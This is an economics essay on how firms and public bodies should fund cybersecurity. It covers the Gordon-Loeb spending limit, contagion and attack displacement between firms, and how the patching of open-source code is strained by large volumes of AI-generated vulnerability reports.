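The review's example is a household appliance maker. Losing one set of its data would cost the firm $100 million, and the chance of a breach is 20 percent. Spending *z* million dollars on security cuts that chance to 0.2/(1 + z). The first million halves it to 10 percent, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The second million saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million, exactly what it costs, so the firm should spend no more than $4 million. If it isn't limited to whole millions, the best amount is √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million, which is 17 percent of the original $20 million expected loss.

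Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of breach function, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. Varian's example of the bank and the shop shows where this number comes from. Each unit of effort costs 1 and cuts the remaining risk by 63 percent, so a party with *A* at stake spends ln *A*, which is (ln *A*)/*A* of the stake. The bank, with 10 at stake, spends 23 percent of it, and the shop, with 4 at stake, spends 35 percent. The share is highest when *A* = e, where it is 1/e.

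The rule needs more than ordinary diminishing returns. According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the proof covers breach functions that are log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a *proportion* of the remaining risk than the one before. At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/(SL) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so reducing the risk from *v* to *S* took at most SL × ln(v/S) dollars. If *x* is the share of the risk that remains, this limit equals vL × x ln(1/x). Since x ln(1/x) is never more than 1/e, spending is at most vL/e.

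Some real choices don't fit this condition. Suppose a factory's obsolete control system carries an expected loss of 100, and replacing it for 60 would remove the risk, while spending 30 would achieve nothing. The factory should spend the 60. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) notes another problem: the rule assumes that a firm finds the best security measures for any given budget. The 37 percent figure offers little guidance to a firm that wastes half its money. Gordon and Loeb also hold the rate of attack constant, an assumption that *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes.

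Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that attackers do not react, and this is the assumption that matters most for other firms. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, treats their model as the special case of his own without such reactions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. It finds that Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent figure is generally too low, and that a firm may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss *L*. The figure is therefore better understood as a property of a certain class of models than as a ceiling for a security budget.

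Gordon and Loeb's original model also leaves out losses to anyone but the firm. A later extension adds the losses of customers and other firms to *L* and applies the same 37 percent limit to the total. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) instead describes the result as an *increase* in the best level of spending of at most 37 percent of the expected loss to others, which doesn't follow. In Varian's setting, a firm with only 1 at stake spends ln 1, or 0. If outsiders also have 1 at stake, the best level is ln 2, or 0.69. This is 35 percent of the combined loss, which is within the limit, but 69 percent of the outsiders' loss. Counting harm to others can therefore change the best level of spending most for firms that have little reason to protect themselves.

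### Partners who can infect each other

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* compares insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. By the same reasoning, a firm that secures its computers also benefits others.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed in *Interdependent Security* (2003) that a firm can have less reason to protect itself when other firms' weak security still puts it at risk. For example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

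Take two firms with connected networks. Each faces a direct breach risk *p* of 0.2 and would lose *L* = 100. An unprotected partner adds a contagion risk *q* of 0.25, the chance that an intruder comes in through the partner's network. (This can be higher than 0.2 because some intruders use the partner only as a doorway and do it no harm.) Protection costs 18 and stops direct breaches but not those that arrive through the partner. A firm can lose the 100 only once. Its expected cost is then:

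| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests** | 18 | 18 + 25 = 43 |
| **Firm does not invest** | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 25 = 40 |

If its partner invests, a firm is better off investing too, because its expected cost is then 18 rather than 20. If its partner does not invest, investing would raise the firm's expected cost from 40 to 43. Protection is worth less in that case because the firm sometimes prevents a direct breach but still loses the 100 through its partner. A firm will therefore pay up to pL = 20 for protection when its partner invests, but only up to pL(1 − q) = 15 when it does not. At a price of 18, it is stable for both firms to invest or for neither to, but their combined expected cost is 36 if both invest and 80 if neither does.

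Other prices give different results:

| Cost of protection | What the two firms do | What would be best for them together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Both invest | Both invest |
| 15 to 20 | Both or neither | Both invest |
| 20 to 40 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 40 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

Between 15 and 20, the firms mainly need reassurance, much as in the weakest-link case. If an industry body promised to pay a firm 4 should its partner fail to invest, investing would cost that firm at most 39, so it would invest. Its partner would then follow, and the industry body would never have to pay. Between 20 and 40, the promise would not be enough, because each firm would rather leave its own network open even when the other invests, so somebody has to subsidize protection or require it.

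AI could help in two ways. If it cut the cost of protection from 18 to 14, each firm would invest whatever the other did. If automated response instead stopped more intruders from moving between the networks, lowering *q* to 0.05, a firm would pay up to 19 even with an unprotected partner, so it would invest at the original price of 18. But having many unprotected partners can outweigh these gains. With ten of them, and *q* at 0.25 for each, a firm would pay only 20 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 1.1.

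The result depends on which attacks protection stops. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) assumes that protection works equally well against a direct attack and an infection from a neighbor. A partner's protection then lowers a firm's incentive to invest instead of raising it. With the same numbers, a firm will pay up to 40, its total expected loss, for protection if its partner is unprotected, but only up to 20 if its partner is protected. If protection costs 30, one firm invests and the other relies on it. Their combined cost is 50 (30 for protection and 20 in expected loss), compared with 60 if both invested.

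Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that economists were too quick to presume that firms underinvest in security. If some firms do little, others may do too much to make up for it. They illustrate this with a star-shaped network, in which one central member connects to four outer ones. In a simpler version, one attack hits one of five firms at random, each infected firm loses 100, and complete protection costs 30. Suppose the central firm does nothing. Each outer firm then faces a 0.4 chance of infection, half of it through the center, so all four buy protection. The central firm's risk is then only 0.2, an expected loss of 20, so it has no reason to buy protection too. The total cost is 4 × 30 + 20 = 140.

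If the central firm bought protection instead, the outer firms would each face a risk of 0.2 and would not buy any. The total cost would be 30 for protection plus 4 × 20 in expected losses, or 110. This outcome is also stable and it is cheaper, although more firms are infected on average (0.8 instead of 0.2). Fewer breaches therefore don't always mean that firms are spending well, because the wrong firms may be buying protection and spending too much on it.

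The older presumption that firms underinvest in security still holds in many networks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every firm underinvests if the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, and the cost of extra security rises steeply enough. Firms also underinvest when they all occupy the same position in the network and make the same choice. Both results apply to random attacks.

### When protection moves the attacker

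An attacker who can choose between firms may attack the one that looks easiest. Grossklags and colleagues call this a "weakest target" game. Suppose an attacker will hit one of two similar firms and cost it 100. Protection costs 10 and makes a firm the harder target, but it would not stop an attacker who had chosen that firm. If neither firm has protection, each faces an even chance of attack and an expected loss of 50. If only one buys protection, it pays 10 and the other loses 100. The other firm therefore buys protection too. Each again faces an even chance of attack, but has also spent 10.

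Real protection usually stops some attacks as well. This protection would be worth its price to the two firms together only if it stopped at least a fifth of attacks, but each firm would buy it even if it stopped none.

Similarly, neighbors buy too much security when their locks only send the burglar next door. Kobayashi expects people to spend too little on information about how burglars work. He suggests they may need to form organizations that produce this information and keep outsiders from getting it, which would make it a club good.

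A firm that invests more in security can divert attacks to other firms in its network. Acemoglu and colleagues (2013) also consider an attacker who sees how well every firm has protected itself and strikes where the infection will do the most damage. They find that in some symmetric networks, under further conditions on costs, firms always overinvest. The summary of the published version, *Network security and contagion* (2016), says only that there may be too much investment. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar reason to doubt that firms underinvest, using a model where firms hold one another's confidential information and attackers look for the least protected holder.

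### Protection that thieves cannot see

By contrast, LoJack, a transmitter hidden in a car, deters theft of every car in the area equally, so a buyer's car is no less likely to be stolen than a neighbor's.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) estimated how much LoJack was worth to people other than its buyers. In high-crime areas, one more LoJack brought benefits of up to 15 times its cost, and the buyers received less than a tenth of the total. If those two figures apply to the same places, a buyer got back at most about one and a half times the cost, which could explain why some people bought it but far too few. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that every three LoJacks in central cities prevented about one theft a year. After LoJack arrived, car theft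 fell by 50 percent in Boston and by almost 20 percent in the Los Angeles area, although other changes may have contributed.

LoJack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford fitted it to certain new models in some states and advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, argued that thieves could now avoid those cars and steal others. In a later version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, he found that the risk of theft fell by 48 percent for the equipped cars, but about 18 percent of the prevented thefts moved to the same models in states without the program, harming their owners.

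AI monitoring inside a company's network resembles the American LoJack, since outside attackers cannot easily tell which firms have it. A server with up-to-date software is more like the advertised Fords, because attackers can often check the software version remotely. But hidden monitoring probably deters attackers less than LoJack deterred thieves. Police made arrests three times as often for stolen cars with LoJack as for those without. An intruder detected by an AI system may lose only his access to one network, and he has little reason to fear arrest if he works from another country. He may also have to replace tools that defenders now recognize, but other firms benefit from this only if the victim tells them what it saw.

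### Targeted and untargeted attacks

For untargeted attacks, the gains to others should usually exceed the losses. The 2017 NotPetya attack began as a campaign against Ukraine and spread through an update to popular accounting software. By Khalid's account, it halted the shipping company Maersk's port operations around the world and cut the drug maker Merck off from critical manufacturing systems, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Self-spreading software can infect any vulnerable network it reaches, so when one network resists it, the others face one fewer source of infection and none is worse off.

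Similarly, when criminals scan the whole internet for machines with a known flaw, a firm that fixes the flaw does not send them to new targets, because they were going to try everyone anyway.

Displacement matters more when attackers have limited time and many suitable victims. A ransomware gang that negotiates each payment by hand can handle only so many at once, so a firm that keeps the gang out frees it to attack another firm. We can't infer from the Mexican figure of 18 percent how often this happens online. Moving to another victim is probably easier for a hacker than for a car thief, who has to find a car and get it to a buyer.

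Some attackers want a particular victim and will not switch to an unrelated one. If a spy is after one company's aircraft designs and the company's defenses are good, he may try a supplier that holds copies of the designs or has access to the company's network. In that case, the company's security spending increases the risk to its suppliers. Because the suppliers' own spending reduces the risk to the company, the company may find it worthwhile to pay for their security.

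AI may change how often one firm's defenses divert attacks to other firms. If a gang can run a hundred attacks at once with little human effort, keeping it out of one network frees little time to attack others, so fewer attacks should be diverted. But AI could also help attackers compare the defenses of thousands of firms and pick the weakest, which would divert more attacks. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

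Whether a defense helps or harms others affects what a government should subsidize. Subsidies for measures that stop infections from spreading, or that raise the attacker's costs everywhere, also help people who did not receive them. Subsidies that only make one firm a harder target than its neighbor may do little for the country as a whole.

### Organizations that cannot afford protection

A private good goes to those who can pay for it. A small hospital with old computers may be unable to afford protection even if it wants it and isn't free riding on anyone else's. If attackers move to easier targets, security spending by richer organizations can also put the hospital at greater risk.

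In 2021 attackers used four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into the systems of more than 30,000 American organizations. Khalid reports that hospitals had interruptions in communication with patients, local governments lost access to administrative systems, and small businesses lost data. Microsoft released free patches to Exchange customers, but applying them properly took staff and skill that many organizations lacked. Others relied on outside contractors, some of whom delayed because they had to test the patches first or had too many clients at once.

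The worst-protected organizations may also spend little because, in Gordon and Loeb's model, the best level of spending does not always rise with the probability of a breach. In one of their families of breach function, spending *z* can reduce a breach probability of *v* to v^(1 + z). With a potential loss of 100, an organization should then spend about 5 if *v* is 0.5, about 21 if it is 0.9 and about 36 if it is 0.97. At 0.99 it should spend nothing, because the first unit would cost 1 and save only 0.99. A hospital in that position might reasonably give up on protecting its old systems.

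But that calculation counts only the hospital's own loss. If a breach would also cost patients 100, the best level of spending rises from zero to about 68. The hospital has no financial reason to spend the 68 unless patients can make it pay for the harm, and even then it may not have the money. A local water utility is in a similar position, since many of the people a shutdown would hurt are its customers.

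Kertai and Castro report that state and local governments often lack the resources to counter sophisticated AI-enabled attacks. They want energy, water, transport and health care to get the kind of defense that Anthropic offers selected organizations through Project Glasswing. They also propose that Congress create a one-time, $500 million program of matching credits for using advanced AI models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems.

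There is a good case for spending public money on this, because patients and residents would share the benefit. But matching credits seem a poor fit for the poorest organizations, because a hospital that cannot pay its share gets nothing. A one-time program also suits a single search for flaws better than the work that follows. A vendor could let a small hospital use its AI model for little more than the cost of computing, but the hospital would still need someone to read the results, test each patch and take machines out of service to install it.

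## Who pays to fix flaws in open-source code?

Much of the code on a company's network comes from people the company has never paid. GitHub reported in *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) that the average cloud program includes more than 500 ready-made components, many of them maintained by unpaid volunteers. A firm that pays to repair one of these components also improves its competitors' security, because they can use the repaired version for free.

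*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. If each firm that uses it had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. The second figure is so much larger because the software is non-rival, so one copy can serve every firm. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites the same research for the estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source. These estimates show that the code is very valuable, but they don't measure the value of one more repair, on which underprovision depends.

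### The life of a patch

One of the flaws Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and then run a convincing copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL had a patch by May 2026. Repairing such a flaw takes several steps, and who has a reason to pay varies from step to step.

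Fixing a flaw starts with discovering it, and the finder can keep the discovery secret. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the details. Outsiders can use the hash to check later what Anthropic had found, but they can't learn the flaw from it now.

The finder then privately reports the flaw to the project's maintainers. By convention, the details become public 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first. Until then, the finder and the maintainers share the knowledge as a very small club.

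The next step is triage, which means reproducing the flaw and judging whether it is real and how much harm it could do. A finder who hires specialists for this buys a private good, but one who sends the raw result to the project uses the maintainers' time, which is a common-pool resource.

Somebody also has to write the patch. AI can draft it, but a maintainer must review it to check whether it breaks anything else, and then maintain it for years.

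A published patch is about as close to a pure public good as a defense can get. But attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which puts users who are slow to install the patch at greater risk.

Installing a fix is a private act by each user, and it can take longer than expected. Zorz, summarizing a six-author piece for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, points out that when an application contains many open-source components, each one needs its own patch and new release, in sequence.

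| Step | Type of good | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Club good while secret, public good once published | Researchers who want a reward, AI developers who want to show what their models can do |
| Triage | Common-pool resource if maintainers do it, private good if the finder hires people | The finder, if it wants the flaw fixed |
| Writing and reviewing the patch | Rival working time that produces a non-rival result | A user with a lot to lose, a donor or a government |
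| Release | Public good | Hardly anyone needs to, since copying is almost free |
| Installation | Private good with some benefit to others | Each user |

A company that sells software goes through the same steps, but its own staff do the triage, patching and release, and customers pay for this through the price of the product. Anthropic reports that businesses used its code-scanning tool, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after launch. By contrast, open-source projects had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May 22, 2026, according to figures quoted on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually had to wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws that businesses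 fixed, and many of the open-source reports were only weeks old.

Open-source software can be repaired quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, its open-source browser, while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs engineers, and most of its income comes from search companies that pay for a place in the browser. Anyone can copy the code, but a copy doesn't come with the millions of users the search companies pay to reach.

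### A shortage older than AI

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL, a library that then protected a large share of the web's encrypted traffic. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After the flaw became public, large technology companies set up a fund for such projects through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source work.

Much the same happened after the 2021 discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j library. GitHub describes Log4j as under-resourced and cites the episode as a reason for starting its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024. Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors. Zorz reports that Apache took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1 percent of the Linux Foundation's $292 million. In both cases the beneficiaries could have paid earlier, but much of the money came only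 after the harm.

Some projects were already struggling to handle vulnerability reports. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) found that a lack of automation for managing vulnerabilities was among the maintainers' greatest difficulties. Some maintainers ignored reports altogether, even though their projects had been vulnerable before.

### Cheap discovery and scarce review

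In April 2019 cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, began a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. Bounties make sense when flaws are hard to find. By January 2026 cURL's bounty was attracting many worthless reports written with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, described receiving seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and handling them all "took a good while". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the bounty that month. In a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained of the "serious mental toll" of such submissions.

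Suppose a valid report of a flaw earns $1,000 and an AI system can write a plausible one for $1. Sending a report is worthwhile even if it has only a 1 percent chance of being valid, because the expected reward is $10. If a maintainer needs 45 minutes to judge each report, the project spends 75 hours on a hundred reports to learn of one flaw on average, and the sender pays nothing for that time.

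By April 2026, Stenberg said that cURL had stopped receiving worthless AI security reports and was getting a growing number of very good ones, almost all written with the help of AI (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in the spring, when AI companies gave selected researchers access to stronger models.

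Good reports can create more work than bad ones because somebody has to fix the flaws they describe. In August 2026 the OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, estimates that reading and understanding a security report takes 30 minutes to an hour, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). If OpenSSL's messages take as long, the time needed to read them has risen from at most nine hours a month to between 35 and 70.

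A hypothetical project shows why this can reduce the number of repairs. Its maintainers have 60 hours a month for security. They need 45 minutes to read each report and five hours to fix each real flaw. Half the reports describe real flaws.

| Reports each month | Hours spent reading | Hours left | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 5 are real | 7.5 | 52.5 | All 5 |
| 70, of which 35 are real | 52.5 | 7.5 | 1 or 2 |

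If the maintainers stopped reading whenever they found something to fix, they would repair about nine flaws, but more than 50 reports would go unread, and one of those might describe the most dangerous flaw. Once all their time is taken, each additional report they read takes away 15 percent of the time needed for a repair. The sender, like a fishing crew in open waters, has no reason to consider this lost time.

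Duplicate reports make the problem worse. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. This changes the aggregation rule for discovery. When people search in different ways, their findings add up, but people who run the same model mostly repeat one another, so protection depends on the best search, while the others still add reports to the queue.

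The kernel project responded by requiring people to report AI-found bugs in public. Torvalds reasoned that if one person found a bug with AI tools, somebody else probably had too (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). Secrecy then protects little, and a public list lets researchers see what others have already reported. But attackers can read the list too and learn of any flaws their own tools missed. Torvalds also asked reporters to write a patch, which would shift some of the work to them.

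Rules like these ration a common-pool resource. A project could go further and charge a small fee for each report, but that would also deter honest researchers who report flaws for free. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that 35 percent of projects formally allow AI-assisted contributions, 10 percent ban them, and most of the rest have no policy yet.

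Her figures come from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, which covered proposed code changes of all kinds. Respondents estimated that a quarter of the changes sent to them were low-quality AI output, rising to 31 percent in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those projects, 64 percent of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. These are estimates by a fairly small group, and Help Net Security reports that three in four maintainers also use AI to help vet contributions.

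### What happened to Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public figures on where flaws get stuck. By May, the company had used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines its May figures with those it published on its dashboard in November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
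| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic hires six outside security firms to check its findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after this check, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report more of the confirmed findings. Another 3,225 went to maintainers without the check and may include false alarms. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

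Patrick Garrity draws a harsher conclusion in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, 15 more than in September. The true number is probably higher. Garrity has also traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalog to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once a fix exists. But even by Anthropic's count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no patch.

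Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the more than 1,600 duplicates don't support Garrity's inference that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October 8 the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November figure for direct reports is 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. Roughly a third of those unverified reports may therefore have wasted maintainers' time, which may be worse for them than if other people had found the same flaws.

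The 94 percent figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how many reports deserve a maintainer's time. Of 34 reports from Anthropic whose status cURL had published by November, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine were still awaiting a decision. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a separate check, in which professional testers examined 97 Anthropic findings of high or critical severity across 48 projects and judged only one invalid, though another 11 were duplicates. cURL may be an unusually hard case, because many people had already searched its code with AI.

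### Paying someone else to check first

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried a different approach in a pilot announced in November (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model scanned six open-source projects and produced thousands of raw findings. GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers tested the rest by hand and worked out fixes. The maintainers received 99 private reports. By November 15, according to 商傳媒, they had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

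That is 56 percent, compared with 12 percent for Anthropic's reports. The six projects were probably easier cases, since all had already received money and security training from GitHub's fund. Their flaws may also have been less serious or easier to repair. Still, the result fits what maintainers say they need. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

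The checking took about two days per project. That is about an hour of work for each report delivered if one researcher worked at a time, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked throughout. Either workload is manageable for Microsoft but heavy for a volunteer.

Suppose that someone else removes the 35 false reports in the hypothetical project above and attaches a proposed fix to each real one. If this cuts reading to 15 minutes and repair to two hours, the maintainers can fix about 25 flaws a month instead of one or two. Paid outside checkers now do some of the work that used up the maintainers' time, which is a common-pool resource.

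OpenAI's Patch the Planet works in a similar way. According to Techzine, security engineers, including some from the firm Trail of Bits, use an OpenAI model to search for flaws, then discuss the results with maintainers. The Go, Python and cURL projects take part. An undated count by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes accepted and another 213 proposed. The accepted fixes equal 23 percent of the reports, though the engineers or maintainers dismissed some of those reports.

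Anthropic has taken the opposite approach for projects that agree to it. Its OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends findings to maintainers without human review. The scans are free, but maintainers have to spend their own time on the findings. This can be worthwhile for a well-staffed project. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He said a report that includes a working attack is especially useful because an engineer can verify it at once.

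### Grants, gifts and public programs

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million for open-source security. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* reports that two Linux Foundation programs, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money and use it to help maintainers handle the large number of security findings they receive. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

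Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of bringing AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among 200,000 projects, the $12.5 million in March grants comes to about $63 each. GitHub's fund concentrates its money on fewer projects. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project receives $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two later checks, with funding tied to verified improvements. At that total of $10,000 per project, the March grants would cover 1,250 projects for one year.

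Some of the other help is computing and software. GitHub added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding, and Google offered AI tools that it already uses on its own systems, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. By August, Anthropic had donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations and was adding $35 million in credits for its own models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

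Credits are worth less to a project than the same amount in cash. They can save maintainers time by paying for drafting patches and sorting reports, but they cannot pay a maintainer's rent. They also cost the giver less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. Since review is scarcer than discovery, the $4 million may do more good per dollar than the $35 million.

Governments have paid for other parts of the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source code. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for these. The average task cost about $152. DARPA asked the finalists to release their systems as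 open source, so the prizes paid for tools that any project can run, which are a public good. AI models have improved greatly since then, but a project still needs somebody to run the tools and judge the results.

Germany pays more directly for maintenance. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, started in 2022 with federal money, contracts with maintainers for specific work on widely used components. By late 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, including Log4j. The fund pays for maintainers' work, which is the step in shortest supply, and taxpayers can support code that no single company would pay to maintain. But users in every other country benefit too, so Germany, like a single firm, has a reason to underfund the work.

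The United States launched Gold Eagle in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program is meant to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, with the Treasury, the Defense Department, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies taking part. If five companies find the same flaw, a clearinghouse could send the maintainer one report instead of five. Companies have also announced their own pooling schemes, including Athena, Lightwell and Akrites.

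Gold Eagle may not bring maintainers much money. The White House said it would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests no new budget. If Gold Eagle only collects and forwards reports, the same maintainers will still have to write or review the patches. It also needs companies to trust it with unrepaired flaws. Some may hesitate, because governments use such flaws for spying and a central list would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

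### Does the money refute underprovision?

These payments show that a public good can attract funding. They would show that supply is adequate only if they covered every repair that is worth more to all users together than it costs, and the backlog suggests that they don't.

Suppose a repair takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, or $4,000. If 10,000 firms use the library, the repair is worth making if it saves them more than 40 cents each on average. Many of the 4,458 reported flaws without a patch would probably pass that test, since Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws in widely used software. Some would not, since maintainers may reject a finding and some flaws are in code that an attacker can hardly reach. Other flaws are recent enough that a patch may be on its way.

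Fixing one more flaw may be worth little if attackers rarely use such flaws. Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws Garrity traced to Anthropic, but most of the 442 probably had patches by the time the public knew about them, so the figure is poor evidence of what attackers would do with flaws that remain unpatched.

A few large beneficiaries appear to be paying to fix the software they use most. Anthropic says the projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* makes the same point about Google, which has run a free testing service for open-source projects since 2016. Software from the six projects in GitHub's pilot is downloaded more than 20 billion times a month. A cloud company that would lose more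 than $4,000 from a flaw has reason to pay for the whole repair, even if no one else contributes.

This kind of self-interest doesn't fully explain the donations. Donors also gain good publicity, and AI developers can show customers how well their models find flaws. The Atlantic Council asks how the organizations "unleashing this flood of security reports" can help projects cope, and calls the March grants a genuine start. Several of the donors build the models that produce these reports, so part of the $12.5 million can be seen as compensation for an externality they helped cause.

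Even if AI makes flaws much cheaper to find, a repair may still go unfunded, and a modest saving on review can matter more. In the example of the forty firms, suppose finding the flaws accounts for 90 of the 100 that the repair costs, and AI reduces that 90 to almost nothing. The remaining 10, for review and patching, is still more than the 8 that any one firm could gain. If AI also cut the 10 to 7, any one of the twenty firms that gain most would have reason to pay for the whole repair.

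### Projects that few people have heard of

The money mostly goes to well-known projects. Anthropic's $35 million in credits is meant partly for patching flaws in widely used projects, though it also supports automated methods that others could copy. Anthropic's OSS Scanner favors established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. It is also meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more, so a lone volunteer with a backlog doesn't fit, however important the code.

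Good evidence on these projects is scarce. Zorz notes that because each open-source project governs itself, figures for the whole field are hard to collect. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452, but the totals don't show whether those were in small projects or busy large ones. The Linux Foundation's survey found that large projects receive the most low-quality contributions, so obscure projects may receive fewer, but they may also have nobody except attackers searching their code for flaws.

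Neglecting an obscure project does the most harm when the code is widely used. XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing data, had one overworked maintainer, so it had good reason to welcome help from a stranger using the name Jia Tan. After about two years of useful work, this person had gained the authority to publish releases, and in 2024 added a backdoor that would let an attacker take over computers. Engadget writes that it could have given hackers control of millions of systems. A Microsoft engineer discovered it while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

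Many companies that relied on XZ Utils had probably never heard of it. A firm cannot pay to maintain a component that it doesn't know it uses, even if its own gain would exceed the whole cost. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, would remedy this, but Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications lack one.

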